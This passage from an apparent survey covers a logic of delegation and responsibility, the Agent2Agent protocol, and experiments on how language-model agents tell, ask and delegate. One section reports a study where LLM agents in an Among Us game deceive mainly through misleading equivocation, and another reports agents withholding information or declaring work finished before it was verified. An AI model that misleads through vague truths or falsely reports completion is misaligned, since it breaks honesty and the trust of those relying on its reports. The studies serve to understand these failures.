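The precondition does not mention A's own view of p, so A may ask even if it is sure of the answer. B does not have to give reasons. If A wants to know why B thinks the van is free, it can use a second new type, Query, in which A always challenges the answer. Verify lets a delegator check whether the recipient agrees with it about the van, the route or the deadline before anyone takes on a duty. If B cannot assert that the van is free, A can find out why or ask another van while there is still time to deliver by noon.

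## Who is responsible after delegation: Norman and Reed's logic

Suppose A has promised the customer box 17 by noon and hands the delivery to B, whose van is free. B's work then has to count as A keeping its promise. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, try to explain how this happens. They describe delegation by how it changes responsibility, whatever type of message the delegator uses.

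### Responsibility for results and for actions

The logic builds on *Imperatives* (1987), a book by the philosopher Charles Hamblin. Hamblin argued that a theory of orders has to keep states (the door is shut) separate from events (somebody shuts the door). In his model, a possible world is a chain of states with events between them. An event is either a deed, which an agent does, or a happening, such as a flood. Reed and Norman (2007), in *A Formal Characterisation of Hamblin's Action-State Semantics*, turned this into a logic with two operators, S for states and T for actions. In notation adapted to the van example:

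```
p           box 17 has reached the customer by noon
d           some agent delivers box 17
d(B)        B delivers box 17 itself

S(B, p)     B is responsible for p's being the case
T(B, d)     B is responsible for some agent's delivering the box
T(B, d(B))  B is responsible for delivering the box itself
```

T(B, d) leaves open who drives, so B can make it true by getting another van to go. Each operator also has a negative use:

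| What B is responsible for | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| B's own action | T(B, d(B)): B delivers the box | T(B, not d(B)): B refrains from delivering it |
| anyone's action | T(B, d): B ensures that somebody delivers it | T(B, not d): B ensures that nobody does |
| a result | S(B, p): B gets the box to the customer by noon | S(B, not p): B keeps this from happening |

Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory treats a delegated task as an action together with its result, but Norman and Reed let A delegate either one alone. Their logic has no rule connecting the two, so an agent that knows B drove across town needs a separate model of cause and effect to infer that the box has arrived.

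Both operators obey a success axiom:

```
S(B, p)  →  p
T(B, d)  →  d
```

In this sense, B is responsible for the delivery only if the delivery happens, whereas in ordinary English B could be responsible for a delivery it never makes.

### Acting through another

A statement about responsibility describes a state, so it can stand inside S. If A gets B to take care of the delivery, the result is S(A, T(B, d)), which means that A is responsible for B's being responsible for the delivery. Norman and Reed adopt two principles for such cases:

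```
QS:  S(A, S(B, p))  →  S(A, p)
QT:  S(A, T(B, d))  →  T(A, d)
```

They correspond to an old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, roughly "whoever acts through another acts in person". QT makes A responsible for the delivery. The success axiom makes B responsible too, because S(A, T(B, d)) implies T(B, d).

QS follows from the rest of the logic because S(B, p) implies p and, in this logic, an agent responsible for something is also responsible for its logical consequences. QT needs its own axiom because S applies only to states, and d is an event.

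In Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's theory, an agent sees to something only if an earlier choice of its own guaranteed the outcome and the outcome was not bound to happen anyway. They also assume that any choice open to one agent can occur together with any choice open to another. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, points out that no agent can then ever see to it that a different agent sees to something, so QS holds only because its first half is never true. Chellas calls this result astonishing and asks why, in a chain of command, one agent should be unable to see to it that another does something.

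Belnap and Perloff's result reflects the fact that A cannot guarantee that B will obey. Norman and Reed can accept this too, because S(A, T(B, d)) is true only if the delivery takes place. B can still refuse, and if it does and nobody delivers the box, the formula is false.

### The patient who goes home

Delegated work usually happens later, so the logic also has an operator F, which means "at some point in a possible future". Norman and Reed test how far responsibility should extend over time with a grim example. A mental health consultant releases a patient from a confined ward, and the patient goes home and murders his family. The reasoning runs:

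```
1.  S(consultant, F(patient at home))
2.  F(patient at home)  ↔  F(S(patient, family murdered))
3.  S(consultant, F(S(patient, family murdered)))

Then either
4.  S(consultant, F(family murdered))
or
5.  F(S(consultant, family murdered))
```

Line 2 is the example's assumption that the murder is possible if and only if the patient can be at home. Line 4 makes the consultant responsible for the *possibility* of a murder, which Norman and Reed compare to professional negligence. Line 5 describes a possible future in which the consultant is responsible for the murder itself, which could support a much more serious charge. Norman and Reed accept the axiom that leads to line 4 but argue against the stronger one that leads to line 5, which they think legal systems generally do not recognise.

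This seems the right choice, although the derivation is less rigorous than it looks. Line 3 comes from a rule that lets one statement replace another only if the two are logically equivalent. Going home is not logically equivalent to a possible murder, so the example works only if line 2 is a law of the model. Line 4 would hold even if the consultant could not have known about the danger, so Norman and Reed add that blame depends on what the consultant knew.

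The consultant did not ask the patient to do anything, so the formulas cover making something possible as well as delegating it. Suppose A gives B a warehouse key so that B can fetch box 17, and the key also makes it possible for B to steal a pallet of televisions. Under the weaker axiom, A is responsible for the possibility of the theft, while under the stronger one, there is a possible future in which A is responsible for the theft itself.

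### From A's intention to A's responsibility

In Norman and Reed's main example, an agent has to submit a report and gets a subordinate to do it. With box 17 in place of the report, the steps are:

1. A has to get the box delivered, so it forms the intention to be responsible for a delivery, T(A, d). It has no van, but it has authority over B.
2. A sends B the imperative T(B, d)!, which tells B to see to it that somebody delivers the box.
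3. Since both agents know about A's authority, the message creates a social commitment, which Norman and Reed write as SCOMM(A, B, T(B, d)).
4. The commitment obliges B to develop a strategy for getting the box delivered.
5. B delivers the box at 11:40. An agent that does something is normally responsible for it, so T(B, d(B)) holds, and therefore T(B, d). (The rule allows exceptions, such as diminished responsibility.)
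6. B has now "whole-heartedly satisfied" the imperative, a notion of Hamblin's. From this, a special rule gives S(A, T(B, d)).
7. By QT, T(A, d) holds, and A has what it intended.

A planning program can work through these steps backwards. If its goal is T(A, d) and it has no van, it can infer that an order to B would achieve that goal.

B never accepts the job in this sequence. In their earlier paper, Reed and Norman write that an imperative requires "instantaneous acquiescence", and that a recipient that objects should usually do so at once. B cannot complete a delivery on the spot, so at half past nine it can only agree to see to it that the delivery happens. The later account has no step for this agreement, which causes no difficulty within a company, where A's rank can create the commitment. But Norman and Reed intend the exclamation mark to cover requests as well as commands. If A has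 no authority over B, a request cannot take A from step 2 to step 3 until B accepts it, as in Fornara and Colombetti's system.

### Succeeding and being lucky

Hamblin distinguishes two ways of satisfying an order. It is *extensionally* satisfied if the result comes about, however that happens. *Whole-hearted* satisfaction also depends on what the recipient does.

The definition uses strategies. A strategy specifies a deed for B at every moment from now on, whatever has happened up to then. It is a strategy *for* A's order only if the box arrives in every possible world in which B follows it. Nobody plans in such detail, so B needs only a partial strategy, which is a set of complete ones and might leave open, for example, whether to take Mill Road or the bridge. B satisfies the order whole-heartedly if, at every moment after A gives it, B has a partial strategy for it and does a deed that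 belongs to that strategy.

Reed and Norman also require the result to come about. Otherwise, if a job has no deadline, B could each day have a strategy of delivering the box the next day, follow it by waiting, and never deliver.

The definition gives these results for box 17:

| What happens | Does the box arrive by noon? | Does B keep to a strategy? | Whole-hearted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B delivers it at 11:40 | yes | yes | yes |
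| B forgets the job, and a neighbour brings the box at eleven | yes | no | no |
| B is on its way when the neighbour brings the box | yes | yes | yes |
| B does everything it can, but the van breaks down | no | until the breakdown | no |
| B forgets the job, and nobody brings the box | no | no | no |

The forgetful van resembles a case of Reed and Norman's in which someone else finishes a report without the recipient's knowledge, and the recipient is not responsible for it. Similarly, the customer has the box, but A cannot conclude that it got the box delivered through B.

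When the neighbour overtakes a van that is already on its way, the formal definition conflicts with Hamblin's own explanation. Hamblin denies that an order is whole-heartedly satisfied if one can say, "It would have come about anyway, what he did was irrelevant to it". B's driving was irrelevant, since the neighbour would have brought the box anyway. But the formal definition does not compare what happened with what would have happened without B, so B passes. B also passes Singh's test for directives.

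The case where the van breaks down is harder to handle. Hamblin notes that when an order fails we may still want to say, "He did everything he could". Under the formal definition, B gets no credit for this. If vans can break down at all, then in some possible world B follows its best plan and the box does not arrive. That plan is therefore not a strategy for the order as defined, so B cannot satisfy the order whole-heartedly even when the van runs perfectly and B delivers the box at 11:40. Wooldridge's "commit" had a similar flaw. A designer would have to leave breakdowns out of the possible worlds, or accept strategies that work under normal conditions.

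### Passing the job on

B can also satisfy A's order by giving the job to another van, D. The whole sequence then repeats inside step 4, with B as the delegator. When D delivers the box, responsibility passes back up the chain:

```
T(D, d)            D has delivered the box
S(B, T(D, d))      D has satisfied B's order
T(B, d)            by QT
S(A, T(B, d))      B has satisfied A's order
T(A, d)            by QT
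```

All three agents are responsible for the delivery. The commitments form a chain, since A's order concerns A and B, and B's order concerns B and D. In Chopra and Singh's system, D would instead owe the delivery directly to A.

(The strict definition of a strategy causes trouble here too. If D might ignore B's order, then sending the order does not guarantee the delivery, and B has no strategy for A's order.)

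A may not want B to pass the job on. In Norman and Reed's example, the delegator chose the recipient because it is the best report writer in the team. Perhaps A chose B because box 17 contains glass and B drives carefully. A can then add a guard to the order:

```
( T(B, d)  and, for every other agent D,  not S(B, T(D, d)) )!
```

B must be responsible for the delivery and must not be responsible for any other agent being responsible for it. D may still end up making the delivery, for example because C asked it to. This does not break the guard, because B did not bring it about.

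Conversely, a customer who is unhappy with a builder's plastering may tell the builder to find somebody who can do it properly. The customer is then ordering that S(B, T(D, d)) hold for some agent D, where B is the builder and d is now the plastering. By QT, the builder is still responsible for the plastering.

Norman and Reed write the guard this way because their logic has no act of delegating that A could forbid. They do not want one, because they think agents should be able to delegate with many or all of a language's existing message types. The guard is a good argument for their view. If A's order instead forbade B to send any "delegate" message, B could still send D an ordinary request, or move box 17 to the shelf where D collects its deliveries. The guard covers these cases too, because it concerns what B brings about rather than what B sends.

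But the success axiom weakens the guard. S(B, T(D, d)) is true only if somebody delivers the box. Suppose B gives D the job and the customer's address, D drops out, and B makes the delivery itself. B has then satisfied the order, including the guard. To keep the address from D, A would need a different guard.

Norman and Reed also criticise Pacheco and Santos for requiring a delegator to hand over all the resources the job needs, since a delegator that leaves the method open may not know what those resources are. If box 17 is in the locked cage, A can send a second message giving B permission to open the cage, so even the kind of delegation that Longin and Nguyen describe does not strictly need its own message type.

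### Orders to a group

An order to several agents can mean different things. "All of you stand up!" requires something of each person, whereas "Someone shut the door!" needs only one. Norman and Reed give each kind a weak and a strong reading. Here X is the group, and x and y are members of it:

| Order | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| to all | every x is responsible for p | every x is responsible for every y's being responsible for p |
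| to at least one | some x is responsible for p | every x is responsible for some y's being responsible for p |

In one example, Alice and John must both complete their timesheets by tomorrow. Alice submits hers and John forgets. On the weak reading, Alice has done all she had to do, but on the strong reading she also had to see to it that John submitted his. In another example, at least one of them must prepare a presentation. On the weak reading, neither can be singled out for blame if nobody prepares it. On the strong reading, each is responsible for seeing to it that one of them does, so each has to pay attention to what the other is doing. Norman and Reed prefer the strong readings because they want to capture joint responsibility.

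Their general definition adds a minimum number. Suppose that two or more of the agents B, C and D should attend a meeting, and let m be the action of attending. Each agent then has the same requirement, which for B is:

```
S(B,  ( T(B, m) and T(C, m) )
   or ( T(B, m) and T(D, m) )
   or ( T(C, m) and T(D, m) ) )
```

The full formula joins this to the same statement about C and the same statement about D. Norman and Reed reason that if B and D agree to go and D then falls ill, the two alternatives involving D are false. B and C can then infer that they both have to attend. If all three go, the order is satisfied several times over.

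However, the formula does not guarantee that two agents will attend the meeting. T(D, m) means that D is responsible for *somebody's* attending, so D could make it true by sending a substitute. And if B orders C to attend and C goes, then T(C, m) is true and, by QT, so is T(B, m). The formula then counts B and C as a team of two, even though only C is at the meeting. To fix this, the formula should use T(B, m(B)), which requires B to attend in person, and likewise for the other agents.

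Norman and Reed's general definition also sets only a minimum ("at least"), with no maximum. They note that a speaker may want exactly one member of a group to act, and they mention "Flip the switch!", where a second flip would undo the first.

### Where the duty comes from

Suppose noon passes and box 17 is still in the warehouse. The success axiom then makes T(B, d) and S(B, p) false, so B is not responsible for the delivery. S(A, T(B, d)) is therefore false, and nothing about A follows from QT. The logic makes both agents responsible for a successful delivery, A by the principle about acting through another, but it makes neither responsible for a failure.

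The negative formulas help only in some cases. If B deliberately kept its van in the depot, B is responsible for not delivering, written T(B, not d(B)). If B forgot, we can conclude only that B did not deliver, because Norman and Reed distinguish happening not to do something from refraining from it.

Responsibility also differs from duty in that duties can conflict. In this logic, no agent can be responsible for both p and not-p, since they cannot both be true. But B can promise A that its van will be outside the customer's door at noon and promise someone else that it will not. B then has two duties and cannot fulfil both.

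Norman and Reed partly acknowledge this. They write that their formulas describe what is the case, not what ought to be, and that their theory has "little or nothing to say" about the normative side of a rule against parking on highways. They also separate what an agent *is* responsible for from what others can *hold* it responsible for, which requires a theory of causes. Yet in the same discussion they imagine aircraft manufacturers who were responsible for providing a safe aircraft and failed, which is a contradiction if "responsible" means S.

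The two uses are compatible if the formula's meaning depends on its position. In the order T(B, d)!, the formula describes what A wants B to make true. As a statement on its own, T(B, d) means that B has done so. On this reading John can fail to satisfy a demand for S(John, p), although S(John, p) is never true. But then the duty comes entirely from the order and the social commitment it creates, and the logic explains neither. Norman and Reed borrow the notation SCOMM for this commitment and say that any suitable language could replace it. They do not define when such a commitment ends, who may cancel it or what follows a breach. Their logic therefore presupposes the recipient's obligation, but it does explain what the recipient has to bring about and why that counts as the delegator's doing.

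The missing rules could come from commitment semantics, but the combination would change what B owes. In the earlier examples, B owed A a result, p, so a neighbour could fulfil the commitment by carrying the box over. In Norman and Reed's sequence, the commitment is to T(B, d), so if B had forgotten the job, it would be in breach even if the neighbour had delivered the box. To detect the breach, A would have to know whether B had been following a strategy all morning, which A cannot tell from the delivery.

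## The Agent2Agent protocol: advertising and delegating without message types

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a current industry standard for communication between agents. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts other open standards for agents. *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare, 2026) recounts this history and explains the design's assumption that an agent never sees another agent's tools, memory, model or plans.

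Between such agents, nobody could check a definition based on beliefs or intentions. A2A has no definitions of that kind, and it has no message types either. Its rules are in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, where "must" marks an absolute requirement and "should" marks one that a developer may set aside for a good reason. (The Model Context Protocol, which often appears alongside A2A, connects an agent to tools and data sources instead of to other agents.)

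The agent that sends requests is the client, and the agent that handles them is the server. In the van example, A is the client and B is the server.

### The Agent Card

B advertises by publishing an Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on its own web domain. Without the addresses and data formats, B's card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Van B",
  "description": "Stock checks and deliveries in town",
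  "version": "1.0.0",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true,
                    "pushNotifications": true },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "stock", "name": "Stock check",
      "description": "Reports whether a box is in the warehouse",
      "tags": ["stock"] },
    { "id": "delivery", "name": "Delivery",
      "description": "Delivers boxes on the same day",
      "tags": ["delivery"],
      "examples": ["Deliver box 12 by 3 pm"] }
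  ]
}
```

The capabilities concern communication. Here B offers live updates over an open connection (streaming) and updates sent to a web address that A supplies (push notifications). Ghumare calls the capabilities "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent that has not declared push notifications must return a specific error when a client tries to set them up. But that rule covers only capabilities an agent has not declared. The specification even has an error for one kind of broken promise, when an agent declares a longer card for authenticated clients but has not set one up.

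The skills describe B's actual business but bind B to much less. According to the specification, they are "largely a descriptive concept" and indicate what the agent is likely to do successfully. No clause requires B to accept a job that matches one of its skills. If A's job arrives when the van is full, B can turn it down, as it could after registering with FIPA's directory. KQML's advertise committed B at least to processing the message. An A2A server must respond to every call with a result or an error, but the protocol imposes this duty whether or not the card mentions deliveries.

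B's provider may sign the card. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that B has a van. A client can also find cards in a registry, but the A2A specification does not require registries to keep their lists accurate, whereas FIPA gave its directory that duty.

### One call for telling, asking and delegating

A sends B everything through the same call, SendMessage. A message must have an identifier, some content and a role, which shows only whether the client or the server sent it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, lists five more fields, all optional, and none of them is a message type. Without the role, A's question and A's job look like this:

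```
SendMessage
{ "message": {
    "messageId": "m1",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Is box 17 in stock?" }] } }

SendMessage
{ "message": {
    "messageId": "m2",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Please deliver box 17 by noon." }] } }
```

B has to work out from the text that the first message is a question and the second is a job. If A told B something instead, such as "Box 17 is fragile", the message would have the same form.

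B decides whether to respond with a direct message or create a task, which is a record with its own identifier and a state that A can check later. *A2A protocol: Demystifying Tasks vs Messages*, a guide for developers, recommends direct messages for early conversation, such as finding out what an agent can do. *Life of a Task*, part of the project's documentation, describes agents that negotiate the scope of a job in messages and then create a task to track the work.

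This choice does not separate asking from delegating. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks what the weather is today, and the agent returns a completed task with a weather report attached. B could also reply to A's job with a direct message such as "Will do", and A would then have no task to check.

| Act | Form in A2A | What identifies the act |
|---|---|---|
| A asks B | SendMessage | the text |
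| A tells B something | SendMessage | the text |
| A delegates to B | SendMessage, usually followed by a task from B | the text |
| B tells A something | a direct message, a status update or a result attached to a task | mainly the text |
| B asks A for details of a job | a status update | the state "input required" |
| B advertises | an Agent Card | the file's format and location |

The state "input required" is the closest A2A comes to labelling a question, but B can use it only within a task that A has started. To warn A unprompted about a warehouse fire, B has to act as a client, and A has to run a server that can receive the warning.

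### Box 17 as a task

By default, SendMessage does not return until the task has ended or paused. If A sent the job at 9:30, it might get no response until B had delivered the box. (Elsewhere, the specification requires the same call to return immediately, so the two clauses conflict.) A can avoid the wait by setting an option called `returnImmediately`, after which B might respond:

```
{ "task": {
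    "id": "t1",
    "contextId": "c1",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED" } } }
```

The rest of the morning could go like this:

| Time | Event | State of task t1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | B asks whether to use the front door or the loading bay | input required |
| 9:33 | A sends "Loading bay" with the identifier t1 | working |
| 10:05 | B finds the box in a locked cage and asks for permission to open it | authorisation required |
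| 10:10 | The warehouse sends B an access code | working |
| 11:40 | B attaches a photo of the signed receipt and ends the task | completed |

The photo is an artifact, A2A's term for something a task produces. The specification recommends returning results as artifacts and using messages only for communication about the work.

In Longin and Nguyen's account of delegation, A hands over permission together with the work. A2A also lets B take on the work first and ask for permission if it turns out to need it, as in the pause at 10:05. Under the specification, an agent might do this to get a person's approval before a destructive action. A can arrange the permission itself, ask someone else to arrange it, or reject the request. If A is handling the delivery as a task for the customer's own agent, it can also pass the request up the chain by putting that task into the same state. The access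 code should go straight to B over a secure channel so that other agents in the chain do not see it.

### What an accepted task commits B to

A2A has no state that means "agreed". "Submitted" means B has acknowledged the task, and "working" means B is processing it. B can also move a task to "rejected", either at the start or later, once it has decided that it "can't or won't proceed". So if B takes the job at 9:30 and drops it at 11:00 for a better-paid one, it has followed the rules. An agent that sends FIPA's agree at least reports that it intends to do the job. Smith and Cohen distinguished refusing a job from reneging on it, but A2A uses "rejected" for both.

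If the van breaks down at 11:15, B can set the task to "failed". Whether it has to tell A depends on how A follows the task:

- **A has opened a stream.** B must give immediate feedback on progress, which presumably includes a breakdown, although the specification does not define progress.
- **A has registered for push notifications.** B must try at least once to deliver each update. But there is no update until B changes the record.
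- **A checks the task itself.** A sees whatever state B last recorded.

The specification doesn't limit how long a task can stay in the state "working", so A could still find it there at one o'clock. But A is better off than a KQML user who sent an achieve message and heard nothing, because A can look up the task at any time and B has to respond.

B alone decides when a task is completed. Marking it completed works like one of Searle's declarations in that it ends the task, but it only asserts that the box was delivered, which could be false. If the customer reports at 11:45 that nothing has arrived, A cannot dispute the completion within task t1, because a finished task accepts no further messages and, as *Life of a Task* explains, cannot restart. A has to begin a new exchange that refers to the old task, and B may reject the new request. In Smith and Cohen's version of the conversation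 for action, by contrast, B remained committed if A disagreed that the job was done.

A can try to stop the delivery with CancelTask. B then attempts to cancel the task but may not succeed. The specification does not require B to bring the box back.

The rules for the two sides come to this:

| Stage | B must | A must | Left to the text or a separate contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published card | list its connection methods accurately; return errors for undeclared features | use the address and settings of a listed connection | which jobs B will take, and at what price |
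| Accepted task | give the task a unique identifier; show it only to authorised clients; send updates in order | acknowledge push notifications and check which task they concern | the deadline, the fee, and whether B has to finish |
| Completed task | accept no more messages about it | nothing further | whether the result is good enough, and what happens if it is not |

A has as few duties as B. A does not have to tell B if the customer no longer wants the box, though the joint-intention account would require it to. If A offers to pay 12 for the delivery, that offer is also just text.

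### Who keeps the record

Since the terms are in the message text, A needs a reliable record of that text. But the specification lets B decide which messages to keep in a task's history, and messages sent before the task existed may be missing. For example, if B wrote "I will deliver by noon for 12" at 9:28 and created task t1 at 9:30, the promise may not appear in t1's history. In commitment semantics B would be the debtor, so B controls the shared record of what it owes.

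A can keep its own copies, but the two agents' records may then differ. Chopra and Singh's rules for keeping records aligned would help only if software could identify which messages were offers, rejections and cancellations. In A2A, software would have to infer this from each message's wording.

Repeated messages can also cause confusion. If A's connection drops just after it sends the job, A has no confirmation that B received it. B may use the message identifier to recognise a second copy, but does not have to, so sending the job again could create two tasks for box 17. Version 1.0 adds ListTasks, a call that returns the tasks a client is allowed to see, so A can now look for the first task before trying again. Ghumare points out in the second part of his guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), that a client that lost its task identifiers previously lost the work as well.

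### Do language models need labels?

Unlike KQML and FIPA's language, A2A has no standard way to mark a sentence as a fact, an offer or a promise, and no message for agreeing to a job. It leaves these distinctions to the message content, which KQML software did not read.

The case for omitting message types is that software can now interpret ordinary language. A language model can usually tell that "Is box 17 in stock?" is a question, and it does not need an agreed vocabulary to recognize that the question concerns a warehouse. The message-type labels were also not fully reliable, as the changes to KQML's deny showed.

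Rachel Neriya Schifter's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) supports this case with experience from Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customers and support cases by passing them to specialist agents. About twenty run inside the same service, and Buzz uses A2A to reach those outside it. When a customer adds its own agent, Buzz reads the Agent Card and turns the skills into a description for the model that chooses where to send each question, so Eon does not have to write code for the new agent. Different KQML systems rarely cooperated in this way.

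This is good evidence that models can use a plain-language advertisement to decide whom to ask, but not that two agents would agree on what they owe each other afterwards. If B replies "I should be able to get there by noon", one model might read this as a promise and another as an estimate. With FIPA's `agree` message, B would at least have explicitly claimed to intend the delivery. How often language-model agents misunderstand each other in such exchanges is an empirical question.

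Eon also had to add a switch on its side of the system that sets whether Buzz may choose an agent on its own or may use it only when a user names it. A card does not make this distinction. Since a model chooses agents by their descriptions, the wording of a card can affect how much work an agent gets. Ghumare compares the example requests in a card to product copy.

Message-type labels remain useful to software that does not read the text. Suppose the warehouse wants to let outsiders ask about stock but not order deliveries. With KQML or FIPA's language, a simple filter could check each message's label, let questions through and block requests for action. The A2A specification allows a server to base its access rules on the skill a client requests, but messages have no standard field for naming a skill, so the filter would need a language model, or the two sides would need to agree on an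 extra field.

A2A allows such additions through extensions. B could declare an extension that labels each message as a question, request, offer or acceptance and specifies what B owes once it accepts. If B marked the extension as required, B would have to return an error to clients that did not support it. Such an extension could restore much of what FIPA's types provided, and could even add public commitments. But if every delivery company wrote its own extension, A would face incompatible dialects, as happened with KQML.

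### What Eon could not send

Eon also found that it needed two kinds of information that A2A did not carry. The first was the identity of the person asking. At Eon, "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so the correct answer depends on who is asking. A2A checks the credentials of the client making the call, but Schifter reports that it has no dedicated place for the identity of the person behind the question. Without this information, the remote agent would treat every question as coming from Buzz.

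Eon's workaround was to put the user's name and session into the context identifier, a field meant for grouping related messages. The remote agent reads the name from this field and looks up data with that user's access rights. This works because Eon controls both agents. Version 1.0 of the protocol advises clients not to invent context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. Eon still uses version 0.3 and warns anyone considering the same method about this advice.

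KQML's broker-one also hid the original sender, but A could use recruit-one instead if B needed to know who was asking. A2A does not offer that choice as standard, so if A passes on a customer's question about box 17, B cannot tell from the standard fields whether that customer is entitled to the answer.

The second gap was provenance, or where an answer came from. In Schifter's example, an agent reports 41,203 successful tasks in the past week. A colleague who sees that number later cannot check it without knowing how the agent arrived at it. Schifter calls this the biggest gap Eon found, and the company wrote an extension that sends details about the data along with the answer.

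In Singh's scheme, an agent vouches, among other things, that it had good reason for its claim, and provenance lets someone else check this. A2A lets B attach any evidence to an answer about box 17, such as the time of the last scan, but does not require it to. Schifter would still choose A2A again, mainly because Buzz can read what a new agent does while it is running.

### How widely companies use it

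The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported the standard and that companies in several industries used it in production. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (August 2026) gave the same total. It also listed built-in support in Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and named Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Atlassian among the software companies that use A2A to connect work across their products.

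Support for the protocol is more common than use. In November, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. This figure is consistent with wider support, because an organisation can back a standard, or build it into a product, without its own agents delegating anything through it.

Companies have also moved to version 1.0 at different speeds. Microsoft announced support in its agent framework for .NET in April (*A2A v1 Is Here*, 2026). MuleSoft, which sells software for linking business systems, switched its connector from version 0.3 in August, breaking compatibility with the connector's earlier releases (*A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026). An agent can offer both versions on one card, so A and B can still work together if one of them has not upgraded.

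## What language-model agents do when they tell, ask and delegate

A2A relies on language models to recognise from the text whether a message is a question, a job or a promise. Recent experiments show which of these kinds of message agents send when they talk freely, and where their telling, asking and delegating go wrong. There is much less evidence on whether labelling messages by type would help.

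### Speech acts in a game of deception

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had agents play a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who carry out tasks, and the rest are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. Every player was an instance of Llama 3.2, which is now an old model. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, 100 in each of 11 configurations.

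Milkowski and Weninger sorted 34,882 of the agents' utterances into Searle's five classes. Two people agreed on 72% of a trial sample of 50, and Google's Gemini agreed with people equally often, so Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini for the rest. It labelled 98% of the utterances as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Assertives made up 0.5% of what crewmates said and 1.7% of what impostors said. Promises were rare, as Milkowski and Weninger had expected, because a promise binds nobody in the simulation. No agent made a declaration.

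The 98% is less certain than it looks. Milkowski and Weninger ran the classifier three times, and only 40.9% of the utterances got the same label each time. Whenever the three labels for an utterance differ, at least one of them is something other than "directive". That applies to 59.1% of the utterances, so about a fifth of all the labels from the three runs, or more, must have been something else. One run or a majority vote could still have produced 98%, but the classifier did not label the dialogue that way consistently. (The overall figure should also be nearer 99%, because crewmates were in the majority and 99.3% of their utterances were directives.)

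An A2A server that infers a message's type from its text has to do the same kind of classification. Orders for a delivery van are probably easier to classify than accusations in a game, but if two people disagree on more than a quarter of the game's utterances, a sender and a receiver may also disagree about a message's type.

### Misleading without lying

Gemini also sorted the deceptive utterances by type, and these results were more stable. It classed 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

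The category probably includes some harmless vagueness. Milkowski and Weninger point out that models can produce such wording without intending to deceive, because training rewards them for sounding plausible and avoiding overt falsehoods.

Even so, the result is a difficulty for definitions that assume sincere senders. FIPA's inform requires the sender to believe the content, which rules out the falsehoods but not true statements chosen to mislead. An impostor that was near Storage can meet this requirement when it tells the others so, even if it hopes they will draw the wrong conclusion. A directive can also be sincere but misleading. An impostor that sends everyone to Electrical to keep them away from the body in Storage does want them to go there.

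Public commitments do not solve this problem either, because a vague reply such as "I should be able to get there by noon" commits the sender to very little. Labelling the reply as a promise or an estimate might help, but the game did not test this because the agents never labelled their own messages.

### Other tasks, other acts

Directives are not the most common message type in every setting. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues tested 13 recent models in groups of five copies. In the runs whose messages they classified, each agent had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions and could test only eight inputs per function. The agents shared a message board, but nobody told them to use it.

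GPT-6 Astra divided the 1,243 messages into 3,326 units and gave each unit one or more labels for what it did. No person checked the labels. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing zero would score about 0.5.

| Model | What its messages did | Gain in score from having the board |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 92% assertions, no requests for information | little or none |
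| Flash 3.8 | 94% assertions, no requests for information | little or none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% directives, more requests for information and commitments than Argon | 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% directives, more requests for information and commitments than Argon | 0.104 |
| Argon 4 | 18% directives, more proposals and acceptances | 0.314 |

Fable's agents mostly solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. In further runs with 16 or 32 tests per function, no other agent read any of these posts when all five agents shared the same functions. An unread post does not meet even the weak completion condition of KQML's tell, which is that the receiver knows what the sender believes.

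In one of Argon's runs, an agent with no authority over the others asked them to hold their queries, and they waited for its first results before running complementary tests. Argon's agents also made and accepted proposals in plain text, whereas KQML has no message type for accepting a proposal.

This is good evidence that current models can coordinate without labels, at least among copies of one model with no reason to mislead each other. It does not show that Argon gained more because it used more directives, since the models differ in many other ways. A comparison with *Among Us* also cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model, and the two studies used different coding schemes.

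### Telling and asking badly

An agent can send the right type of message and still communicate badly. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, lists 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. An agent that withholds information fails to tell, one that goes ahead without seeking clarification fails to ask, and one that departs from the task specification fails to do the job delegated to it. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the same taxonomy to newer systems and groups the 14 modes into faults of system design, misalignment between agents and poor checking of results.

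*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) groups descriptions of failures on puzzles such as crosswords, mazes and seating plans. In 78 of the descriptions, an agent gave incomplete information about attributes, and in 64 it stated incorrect counts without confirming them. Failures to ask include 33 in which an agent did not clarify conflicting constraints and 109 in which it moved without confirming the layout.

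*AgentWorld* (2026) classifies 61 communication failures in long collaborative tasks. The largest group (23) is stale or redundant messages, including questions somebody had already answered. Another ten involved confusion about roles, such as asking the wrong agent for coal. In seven cases, an agent declared the work finished before anyone had verified the last steps, and in A2A such a declaration would be final.

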